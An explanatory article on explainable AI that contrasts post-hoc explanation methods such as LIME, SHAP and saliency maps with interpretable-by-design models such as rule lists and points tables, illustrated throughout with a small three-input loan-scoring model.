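# Explainable AI: explaining a trained system after the fact and designing it to be explicable in advance

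## What it means to explain an AI system before or after it acts

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs and workings of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

Machine learning produces a *model*, a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case (the *input*) and returns a result (the *output*). Developers *train* a model by running a procedure that repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. A lender might train a model on the records of earlier borrowers and then run it on new applicants. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "output" to mean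 the outcome of a task or an action the system takes, such as a denied loan, a list of recommended films or the navigation of an automated car.

Some trained models are short enough to read, but many are *black boxes*, meaning that a person cannot follow their workings. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) gives two reasons for this, which are that the owner keeps the model secret or that the model is too complicated to understand. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes the complicated kind as functions that may hold millions of interdependent values. An owner can end secrecy by publishing the model, but publishing it does not make it less complex. Complexity also depends on the observer. An engineer may easily understand a model that a customer finds impenetrable, which is why Sokol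 and Vogt describe opaqueness as a spectrum rather than two categories.

### A loan model with three inputs

A very small model is enough to pin down the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose a lender asks each applicant three yes/no questions. Does the applicant have a steady income (S)? Is the applicant's existing debt low (D)? Is the applicant's record free of missed payments (M)? Each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the model computes

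score = 20 + 20S + 10D + 40(D and M)

where "D and M" equals 1 if both answers are yes and 0 otherwise. The lender approves a score of 60 or more and refuses anything lower. Three yes/no inputs allow eight kinds of applicant.

| Steady income (S) | Low debt (D) | No missed payments (M) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 20 | Refused |
| No | No | Yes | 20 | Refused |
| No | Yes | No | 30 | Refused |
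| No | Yes | Yes | 70 | Approved |
| Yes | No | No | 40 | Refused |
| Yes | No | Yes | 40 | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50 | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90 | Approved |

Only the two kinds of applicant with both low debt and no missed payments get the loan. The lender could also print the formula on a leaflet as a points table. Everyone starts with 20 points. A steady income adds 20, low debt adds 10, and low debt together with no missed payments adds another 40. Applicants with at least 60 points get the loan.

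Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". They use "process" to mean the design and workflow behind the system, including its documentation and information about the data its developers used. The definition is deliberately broad and does not require an explanation to be correct or even intelligible. NIST covers those requirements in others of its four principles.

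A *local explanation* covers one output or a few. For example, an applicant with a steady income, low debt and a missed payment scored 50, which is 10 points short. A *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour as a whole, as the points table does. Anyone with the points table can produce a local explanation for any applicant by applying the table to that applicant's answers. The reverse is harder, because someone who knows only why the lender refused one application would still have to guess about the other seven rows.

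Explanations also differ in *faithfulness*, the degree to which they match what the model actually computes. NIST calls this explanation accuracy, and Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the system reached the right answer. Suppose a clerk tells an applicant that she was refused because of her postcode, but the model has no postcode input. The explanation is unfaithful whether or not the refusal was sound. A faithful explanation can also accompany a bad decision.

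### Before what, and after what?

In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) try to unify the field's definitions because, in their view, no universally applicable one exists yet. They classify explanations solely by when they are given. An explanation is *ante-hoc* if it comes before the event it explains and *post-hoc* if it comes after, with a further category for explanations given during the event. In their running example, a man tries several times to order a coffee from a smart coffee machine and gives up. He later gets a post-hoc explanation on his phone, which tells him that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, also sorts explanations by timing, into ex-ante, run-time and post-hoc.

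"Ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" are Latin for "before this" and "after this", but researchers disagree about what "this" is. Much of the machine-learning literature takes it to be the model's training, regardless of whether the model has decided any cases yet. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) define post-hoc methods as those that people apply after training, and ante-hoc methods as those that developers build in while designing or training the model. Phillips and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between "self-interpretable" models, which a person can read directly, and post-hoc explanations, which usually come from separate software. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) instead take "this" to be the moment when somebody needs an explanation. They call transparent models ante-hoc because such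 a model can supply one at any point.

Sokol and Vogt find that authors use "post-hoc" fairly consistently but "ante-hoc" inconsistently. Some authors use "ante-hoc" for a model that explains itself, others for a model that gives its prediction and explanation together, and others for a model whose structure respects the known constraints of its domain. Mumuni and Mumuni also distinguish models that are readable because they are simple, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs, from models that are readable only because their designers added something to make them so. Not everyone uses the same name for both kinds. The term *interpretable-by-design model*, meaning a model built so that a person can read how it reaches its outputs, can cover all of these. Pratesi, Guidotti and Sokol use similar wording in the reference entry *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design* and treat it as a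 synonym for ante-hoc.

The term "prospective" comes from another field, the study of user interfaces. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who founded a human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland, contrasted "retrospective explanations" with "prospective user interfaces" in the slides for his 2021 talk *Human-Centered AI*. Using a mortgage application as his example, he compared a post-hoc report on the decision with an interactive screen. The stated goal was to prevent confusion and surprise. In *Prospective Explanations*, Nair and Tommasi (2022) adopted the word for a tool that lets users change some inputs and see how the likely outcomes change.

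Their tool, however, explains a model without examining its internal workings. It uses a *surrogate model*, a simpler model fitted to imitate a black box and used to explain it. In a 2021 post about the system, Nair writes that the surrogate learns from the original model's outputs rather than from what really happened in each case, so it represents the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

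The classification of this tool depends on the definition. In Shneiderman's usage, it is prospective. For Leue and colleagues, it is ante-hoc whenever someone consults it before a decision. For Mumuni and Mumuni, it is post-hoc, because somebody built the surrogate after training the original. None of these labels is wrong, but a reader who misses the change of definition will conclude that "before" and "built to be readable" are the same property.

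### Two questions that the labels run together

The labels answer two questions at once, and the answers can vary independently:

- When is the account available: before the system gives its output on a case, or only afterwards?
- What does the account come from: the model itself, or a separate approximation of it?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) emphasize the timing of explanations in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, an article on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Sokol and Vogt classify explanations by source. They call an explanation *endogenous* if it comes directly from the model and *exogenous* if it comes from a separate explanatory model or uses a different representation of the data. Combining timing and source gives four kinds of explanation. The loan model can illustrate all four, because even this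 formula is a black box if it is kept secret.

| | Available before the output | Available only after the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Read off the model itself** | The lender publishes its points table in advance | A clerk takes a refused applicant through the points table |
| **Read off a separate approximation** | An applicant explores a surrogate before applying | An analyst fits a surrogate around one past decision |

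The analyst's surrogate, at the bottom right, is a simple model used to explain a lender's decision when the lender keeps its formula secret. After the lender refuses an application, an analyst who can submit test applications tries several that differ slightly from the refused one, records the outputs, fits the simple model to them and draws an explanation from it. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this kind of work to scientific modelling. Newton's physics works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and a local approximation is likewise accurate only for part of the original model. Someone who doesn't know the limits of that part can easily apply the explanation beyond them.

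The clerk also explains the refusal after it happens, but without approximating anything. The applicant started with 20 points, gained 20 for a steady income and 10 for low debt, missed the 40 because of a late payment, and finished on 50. This explanation is post-hoc in its timing, but it is faithful as long as the clerk reads and adds correctly. Sokol and Vogt make the general point with decision trees, which are flow charts of yes/no questions. When a tree is too large to understand as a whole, a program can extract the one branch that applies to a given case. The program runs after the fact, but the branch it extracts is still true of the model. The explanation may well be partial, since one branch doesn't describe the rest of the tree.

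A surrogate can also be used before a loan application. A consumer group could put an imitation of the lender's model on a website, where a prospective borrower could enter her details and ask what would happen if she paid off some debt first. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that an approximation can answer such "what if" questions over the range where it matches the original. The borrower would get an answer in time to use it, but the lender's model may give a different one.

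A loan applicant who has the lender's published points table needs no imitation of the model. She can add up her score from her own three answers, and so knows the decision and the reasons for it before the lender opens her file. Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation given in advance can logically address only how a system works in general, because nobody can know the rationale of a specific decision before it is made. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) repeats the argument. But Wachter and colleagues make an exception that covers the points table: if a model is simple or linear and its owner discloses it fully, one can in principle predict the rationale of a specific decision. For a model that nobody can read, the general argument still holds, and advance information is limited to the kind that Wachter and colleagues list for a credit-scoring system,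 namely the types of data it considers, its purpose and the likely consequences of a score.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model produced by a separate procedure, usually for an output already given. A *prospective explanation* is an account that lets a person work out what the system will do on a case before it acts. The clerk's walk-through is strictly neither, but an explanation can also be both. If the website's surrogate is good enough to predict the lender's decisions, what the borrower learns from it is a prospective explanation. It is also a post-hoc explanation, because a separate procedure produced it.

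A readable model does not guarantee a prospective explanation. If a lender builds a points table but keeps it secret, its staff can see how the model decides but applicants cannot. To explain decisions in advance, the lender has to publish the table as well as make it readable. A table published in January can also explain a refusal in June, whereas an explanation fitted to the June refusal afterwards could not have helped anyone who applied in January.

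In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, a reply to Wachter and colleagues, Selbst and Powles (2017) argue that "ironclad separations" between before and after, or between system and decision, miss the point. They care about whether the information lets a person do something, such as contest a decision or judge whether she has a claim for discrimination. This is a persuasive reading of a legal right and a fair warning against treating any one type of explanation as good in itself. The distinctions still matter, though, because the timing and source of an explanation limit what a person can do with it. An explanation that arrives after a refusal can support a challenge or a better second application, but it comes too late to spare anyone the first one.

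### Who wants explanations

The purpose of an explanation depends on who asks for it. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system's builders asking whether it works as intended and complies with equality law. A person affected by the system's decision is more likely to ask whether the treatment was fair, or "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" According to Phillips and colleagues, regulators want to know whether the system meets the rules that apply to it. For the loan model, a developer might check that the 40-point item behaves as planned, a refused applicant cares about one row of the table, and a regulator would want all eight rows and probably an explanation of why the lender chose those three questions.

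The audiences for an explanation also differ in how much time and expertise they have. Rosenfeld and Richardson divide them into regular users, expert users and outside entities such as regulators. They expect an expert checking legal compliance to spend a long time on fine detail, while a short, direct explanation suits a regular user better. Phillips and colleagues point out that a detailed explanation may reflect the system's processing accurately but be of little use to a lay reader, while a brief one may be easy to understand but leave out much of the system. Selbst and Powles argue that under the GDPR the information must be meaningful to the affected person, who presumably has no particular technical expertise.

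An explanation that serves one audience can harm another. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that in security systems, an explanation written for the designer becomes dangerous if an attacker gets it. A model that experts read easily can also mislead other people. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues that showed people a drawing of a decision tree and asked them to name its most important feature. People tended to pick the feature at the top, which is not necessarily the most important.

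## The case for explaining trained systems after the fact

Post-hoc methods leave a trained model unchanged, so a hospital can use them to examine a complex diagnostic model that it has spent years building and checking. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, presents them as a response to tasks where a readable model would be much less accurate or efficient than a black box. Many developers think image recognition, game playing and translation are such tasks. The leading models for these tasks are *deep neural networks*, which pass an input through many layers of simple calculations and can contain hundreds of billions of adjustable connections. Critics dispute how often readable models are less accurate. But the case for post-hoc methods requires only that readable models are less accurate for some tasks, and the many black boxes already in use are another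 reason to have these methods.

Many post-hoc methods are *model-agnostic*, meaning that they only query the model and work the same way whatever is inside it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that such a method can explain models that nobody has invented yet. It also lets a developer compare candidate models on the same terms, even if they work in completely different ways.

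An explanation can reveal a fault that accuracy figures don't. Ribeiro and colleagues recall a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the outcome. A model trained on it could do well in testing, because the test records had the same correlation, and then fail on new patients. The problem would be hard to notice from the predictions alone, but a list of the inputs that contributed most to them would include the ID number.

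### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in the same paper. It builds a surrogate for a single output in five steps:

1. The analyst describes the case as a set of parts that a person can recognize, such as the words in a document, the patches of an image or the answers on a loan form.
2. The program makes many variants of the case by removing parts at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
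3. It runs the black box on every variant and records the outputs.
4. It gives each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original case.
5. It fits a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum in which each part adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Those amounts are the explanation.

Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, L measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs near the case, π is the closeness weight and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the standard version, L is the total of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the variants z. The weight is π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the variant and the original case, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω simply rules out any explanation with more than a chosen number of parts.

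The loan model with three inputs gives a small example. Take the applicant who answers yes to all three questions and scores 90. Only eight variants exist, so the program can query all of them instead of sampling. If each changed answer halves a variant's weight, the best-fitting sum is

2.2 + 20S + 36.7D + 26.7M

According to this explanation, low debt raised the applicant's score the most, followed by having no missed payments and then steady income. The surrogate gives a score of 85.6 instead of 90, and nothing in it represents the 40-point bonus for having both low debt and no missed payments. Yet with the lender's cut-off of 60, it gives the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant.

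That success depends on the weighting. If every variant counts equally, the best-fitting sum becomes 10 + 20S + 30D + 20M. This sum gives exactly 60 points to an applicant with a steady income, low debt and a missed payment, but the lender refuses that applicant.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features per case, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. They acknowledged that LIME will not work everywhere. For instance, if a black box labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why, because the tone is in all of them.

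### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME is a form of *feature attribution*, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. Another form uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. For a model, the inputs are the players and the output is the payout.

The calculation needs a *baseline*, a reference case to compare with. For the loan model, the baseline can be an applicant who answers no to everything and scores 20. From there, we switch the answers to yes one at a time and record how many points each switch adds. The order matters, because a clean payment record adds 40 points if the low-debt answer is already yes and nothing otherwise. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

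| Order of switching to yes | S adds | D adds | M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, D, M | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| S, M, D | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| D, S, M | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| D, M, S | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| M, S, D | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| M, D, S | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| **Average** | **20** | **30** | **20** |

Low debt gets its own 10 points plus half of the 40-point bonus, and the clean record gets the other half. The general formula for input i is

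φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every group A of inputs other than i, where |A| is the number of inputs in the group and n is the total number of inputs. The term v(A) is the model's output when the inputs in A have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of A come before i.

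The three values add up to 70, which is the applicant's score of 90 minus the baseline's 20. Shapley values always account for the whole difference between the two outputs, a property that Sarpong and Commey (2026) call completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The LIME surrogate above lacks this property, because its terms add up to 85.6 and the true score is 90.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method known as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea. They proved that among explanations that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the sum must match the model's output, a feature missing from the case must get no credit, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are. They also found that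 LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values with one choice of weights. The LIME result matters in practice because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each added input. Three inputs give 8 groups and 30 give more than a billion, so programs have to estimate the values from a sample of groups.

The guarantee holds only relative to a chosen baseline. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the baseline is usually the model's average output or its output for a neutral input, such as an empty piece of text. SHAP uses the average. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the average score is 45, and the same applicant's values become 10 for income, 20 for debt and 15 for payment record. They add up to 45, as they should, but income and payment record no longer tie. Both sets of values are correct, because they are measured from different baselines, the worst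 case and the average. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on such assumptions and that anyone who publishes attributions should state them.

### Saliency maps and partial dependence plots

For images, a *saliency map* shows the attributions as a heat map over the picture. One simple kind colours each pixel by how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses the network's internal layers to find the regions that support a given label. Grad-CAM, a later version, works with more kinds of network. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* describes Grad-CAM as a widely used tool for auditing medical imaging models. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. Unlike LIME, these techniques need access to the network's internals,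 but they don't change the network.

A *partial dependence plot* describes the model as a whole. The analyst sets one input to the same value for every case in a dataset, leaves the other inputs unchanged and averages the outputs. The analyst then repeats this for other values and plots the averages as a curve. If the eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the average score is 35 when everyone has a missed payment and 55 when nobody does. The 20-point rise is correct as an average, but no applicant would gain 20 points, because a clean record adds 40 points for people with low debt and nothing for everyone else.

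### Why a false model can still explain

Because a surrogate only approximates the black box, critics conclude that post-hoc methods produce rationalizations, meaning plausible stories that do not give the real reasons. Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues (2021), who call the result "ersatz understanding". As Fleisher sets out the objection, an explanation model computes a different function from the black box and reproduces the black box's outputs imperfectly. Such a model probably cannot give anyone much understanding, so post-hoc explanations do not either.

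Fleisher accepts that explanation models have both faults but argues that they can still give real understanding, as many scientific models with the same faults do. Some disagreement with the black box is almost unavoidable, because a readable model that matched it on every case would be just as accurate and could replace it.

Scientists regularly use *idealizations*, which are deliberate misrepresentations. The ideal gas law describes a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the attraction between real molecules, is more accurate. A student who learns the simpler law still gains some understanding of how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and physicists know the conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. Biologists use an even less realistic model to explain why vampire bats feed their hungry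 neighbours. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher follows the philosopher Angela Potochnik in arguing that such assumptions help isolate the pattern the biologists want to explain.

In Fleisher's view, LIME simplifies in the same way. It produces a model that a person can follow, and it marks some factors as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, as the gas law does with the forces between molecules. The loan model shows how this can succeed. If the analyst limits the explanation to two inputs, LIME keeps debt and missed payments and drops steady income. The resulting surrogate misrepresents the score, because a steady income adds 20 points. But income never changes a decision, so the surrogate still gets all eight decisions right and draws attention to the two inputs that determine them.

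Some omissions are more harmful. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) suggests that an omission spoils an explanation when the missing detail affects which change would have led to a different result. A driver can truthfully say that the engine died because she forgot to press the clutch pedal, without describing the rest of the car. But the loan surrogate can mislead an applicant who has high debt. It gives 26.7 points for a clean payment record, so the applicant might work on that record to get closer to approval, even though the score would not change.

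Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that distortion is normal in science but argues that each distortion must be justified. Her example of an unjustified one comes from a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution by RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computing time, the modellers let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the simplification was later dropped.

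One test Sullivan proposes for surrogates requires the surrogate to give the same output as the black box for every input. Another requires the black box's decision to stay the same when the analyst removes every feature that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. The two-input loan surrogate passes both tests on decisions, which is easy to check because there are only eight cases. Real surrogates do less well. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method's agreement with the black box only approached 85%, and she knew of no experiment that applied the second test. She also cites work in which researchers built models for which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the most important feature. She concludes that both methods are prone to failure as idealizations.

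Sullivan's criticism does not refute Fleisher's main point. An unfaithful surrogate can give understanding, but users have to check whether a particular surrogate does. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) reaches a similar position from Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science. On this view, an account of a black box has to fit what people can observe and be useful to them, but it does not have to be literally true.

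### Spurious cues that later tests confirmed

The best evidence for post-hoc methods comes from cases where researchers used other means to check what an explanation suggested. Many of these cases involve *spurious cues*, features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes skin images in which band-aids appeared mostly next to harmless marks, so models learned to associate band-aids with a benign result.

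In an early success for LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The model was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the model's accuracy on these was only 57.3%, not far above guessing.

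A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading features by hand, got 88.6% on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% on the web pages. A developer who looked only at the newsgroup scores would have picked the worse model. In another experiment, crowd workers with no training in machine learning read LIME explanations and marked words for deletion. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained models did much better on the web pages.

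The same paper contains a better-known experiment with huskies and wolves, but it tested whether people could spot a fault the researchers had planted. They trained a model on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

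Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for faults that nobody had planted. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The researchers studied models that learn from unlabelled data and that other developers build their own systems on. One experiment combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from an online COVID-19 collection. A classifier built on an existing medical image model reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged across the two classes, but it flagged 40% of the negative cases in the COVID-19 collection as positive.

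To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues used a version of LRP that shows which parts of two images lead a model to treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, it highlighted text printed on the images. This would account for the false alarms, since negative images in the same collection could carry similar text. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* notes that DeGrave and colleagues also found that COVID-19 detectors relied on text markers and image borders.

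The X-ray result is suggestive, but Kauffmann and colleagues confirmed two other cues more directly by changing the data. CLIP, a general-purpose model trained to match images with text, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. The researchers put a logo on every picture in a test with eight types of truck, so that it no longer helped to tell the types apart, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

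The other case was a system that looks for manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph with pictures of defect-free products. Explanations traced part of its scores to very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a smoother way of resizing the photographs, which removes such detail, the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images were, if anything, better. A factory that upgraded its image software could have had the same failure, and nobody could have predicted it from the original test results.

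More recent work on X-rays also combines explanations with deliberate changes to the data. *RoentMod* adds synthetic signs of disease to real, healthy chest X-rays and measures how a model's predictions change. Saliency maps then show which region of the image influenced the prediction, so researchers can tell whether the model responded to the added disease or to something else.

### From a model's behaviour to a scientific finding

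Scientists also use post-hoc methods to learn about the world. If a model predicts a disease well, the features it relies on may be a clue to the disease itself. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) justifies this practice with two principles. *Mediated understanding* treats an explanation as one step in a cycle in which the explanation suggests a hypothesis, researchers who know the subject judge whether it is worth pursuing, and an experiment or measurement tests it. *Bounded factivity* means accepting an explanation as true only within stated limits. People may read what they want into explanations, but Oh points out that human experts have the same weakness and often cannot say how they reached a judgement. Scientists have found ways to manage experts' bias without ignoring their judgement, and researchers can probe a model far more systematically than a person's mind.

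Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes, which Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) have since published as *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*. As Oh describes the 2024 version, the team trained models on images of pancreas tissue stained to mark different kinds of cell, then used attribution methods to see what the models relied on. Research on the disease has centred on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied mainly on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures.

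The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. The team measured the distance in micrometres from an islet to the nearest fat cells and, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index, found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Because the test used measured distances, the association does not depend on whether the heat maps were faithful to the model. It is still a hypothesis that the fat cells impair the islets.

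Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly predictive model would not show that the phenomenon works the way the model does, because a model can reach the right answers through a different process from the one in nature. The explanation can supply a candidate hypothesis if existing theory or other evidence supports it, but support for a mechanism has to come from outside the model. Some researchers already report their results this way. *Interpretable Multi-Cancer Early Detection Using SHAP-Based Machine Learning on Tumor-Educated Platelet RNA* names three candidate genes and calls them hypothesis-generating until laboratory experiments confirm their role.

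*Addressing antimicrobial resistance* describes a search for new antibiotics in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard trained neural networks on the antibiotic activity and toxicity of 39,312 compounds. They used the networks to make predictions for 12,076,365 other compounds, identified the chemical substructures associated with predicted activity, and successfully tested the top compounds. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* credits the work to Wong and colleagues (2024) and describes it as the discovery of a new structural class of antibiotics. The laboratory tests confirm the compounds' activity directly, so that result would hold even if the explanations had misdescribed the networks. The explanations helped the chemists find a class of related molecules, whereas the predictions alone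 would have given them a ranked list.

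## The case for designing models to be explicable

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people who make decisions such as setting bail should use a model they can read, and should consider a black box only if no readable model performs as well. A judge can't test a bail decision in advance, whereas a laboratory can test a promising antibiotic before any patient takes it. Little harm therefore follows if someone misreads the model that suggested the antibiotic.

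Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, starts by pointing out that if an explanation model agrees with a black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which. Fleisher is prepared to accept such errors and compares them to the simplifications in the gas law. But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, whereas a defendant who receives an explanation doesn't know whether hers is wrong.

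An explanation model can also match the outputs and still give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation model can give weight to race even if COMPAS depends on it only through those correlations. The company keeps its formula secret, so outsiders can't read it to find out whether it uses race.

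Rudin also thinks people are more likely to make mistakes when they use black boxes. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but many may not know to do so. The tool also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, more than half of defendants will have an error in their file.

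Rudin suggests barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Either rule would force developers to try an interpretable model first. In her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

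### Rule lists and points tables

A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the outcome. The loan model with three inputs reduces to a list with a single rule: approve if the applicant has low debt and no missed payments, and otherwise refuse. Grouping the eight kinds of applicant by debt and missed payments shows that the rule gets every decision right.

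| Low debt | No missed payments | Score without steady income | Score with steady income | Decision in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20 | 40 | Refused |
| No | Yes | 20 | 40 | Refused |
| Yes | No | 30 | 50 | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | 70 | 90 | Approved |

A steady income always adds 20 points, but it never changes whether an applicant reaches the cut-off of 60. Applicants without both of the other answers score at most 50, and those with both score at least 70. The lender's original formula was readable too, but an applicant could easily have concluded from it that finding steady work would help. The rule prevents that mistake because it uses only the other two answers. It also shows that the lender can stop asking about income, unless it uses the score for something else, such as setting the interest rate.

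Here the rule came from inspecting a known formula. An algorithm called CORELS learns rule lists directly from data by searching for the list that minimizes

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth including. Suppose the eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common. An empty list, which refuses everyone, misclassifies two of the eight, for a total of 0.25. The one-rule list misclassifies none and totals 0.01. A second rule about income would add another 0.01 and correct nothing, so the program leaves it out.

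Even a small dataset allows far too many possible rule lists to check one by one. CORELS uses mathematical results to discard huge groups of lists at once and can still prove that the list it returns is the best. Older methods add one condition at a time and never revisit their choices, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would do.

With data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to produce this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

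1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions, false positives and false negatives on the Broward County data. The list may still be unfair. For example, it treats young men more harshly than young women, but anyone can see this and object.

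A *points table* suits problems where several facts each count a little. For the loan decisions, the table could give one point for low debt and one for no missed payments, and require two points for approval. Doctors have written such tables by hand for decades. An algorithm called RiskSLIM learns them from data, choosing a whole number between −10 and 10 for each input and applying a fixed penalty for every number that isn't zero. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is easier but tends to give less accurate tables.

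One RiskSLIM table predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24, and takes a point away for being 40 or over. Two further items concern the prior arrests. The total converts to a probability by the formula

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so a score of 1 means a 50% risk. A 20-year-old whose two prior arrests earn only the first of these points scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. With the same record, a 45-year-old scores 0 and has a risk of 26.9%. Prisoners could work this out for themselves before any hearing.

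### Additive models and the asthma problem

Points tables are crude when an input can take many values. The RiskSLIM table treats a 25-year-old and a 39-year-old alike, for instance. A *generalized additive model* replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input. In the version with pairwise terms, the score is

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, and each fᵢ is a curve learned from the data. The last sum covers selected pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For a yes/no outcome, a final step turns the score into a probability, as in the RiskSLIM table.

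Each curve shows an input's value on the horizontal axis and the number of points it contributes on the vertical axis. Changes within a flat stretch make no difference, and a sudden step marks a threshold in the model. A pairwise term is a grid with one input along each side and the points in the cells. Adding up the points for a case gives its exact score. The result looks like a SHAP explanation, but here the sum is the model itself.

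The lender's formula is already an additive model, with the 40-point bonus as its one pairwise term. Readers need the grid as well as the curves to see the full effect of low debt, which adds 10 points on its own but 50 for an applicant with no missed payments.

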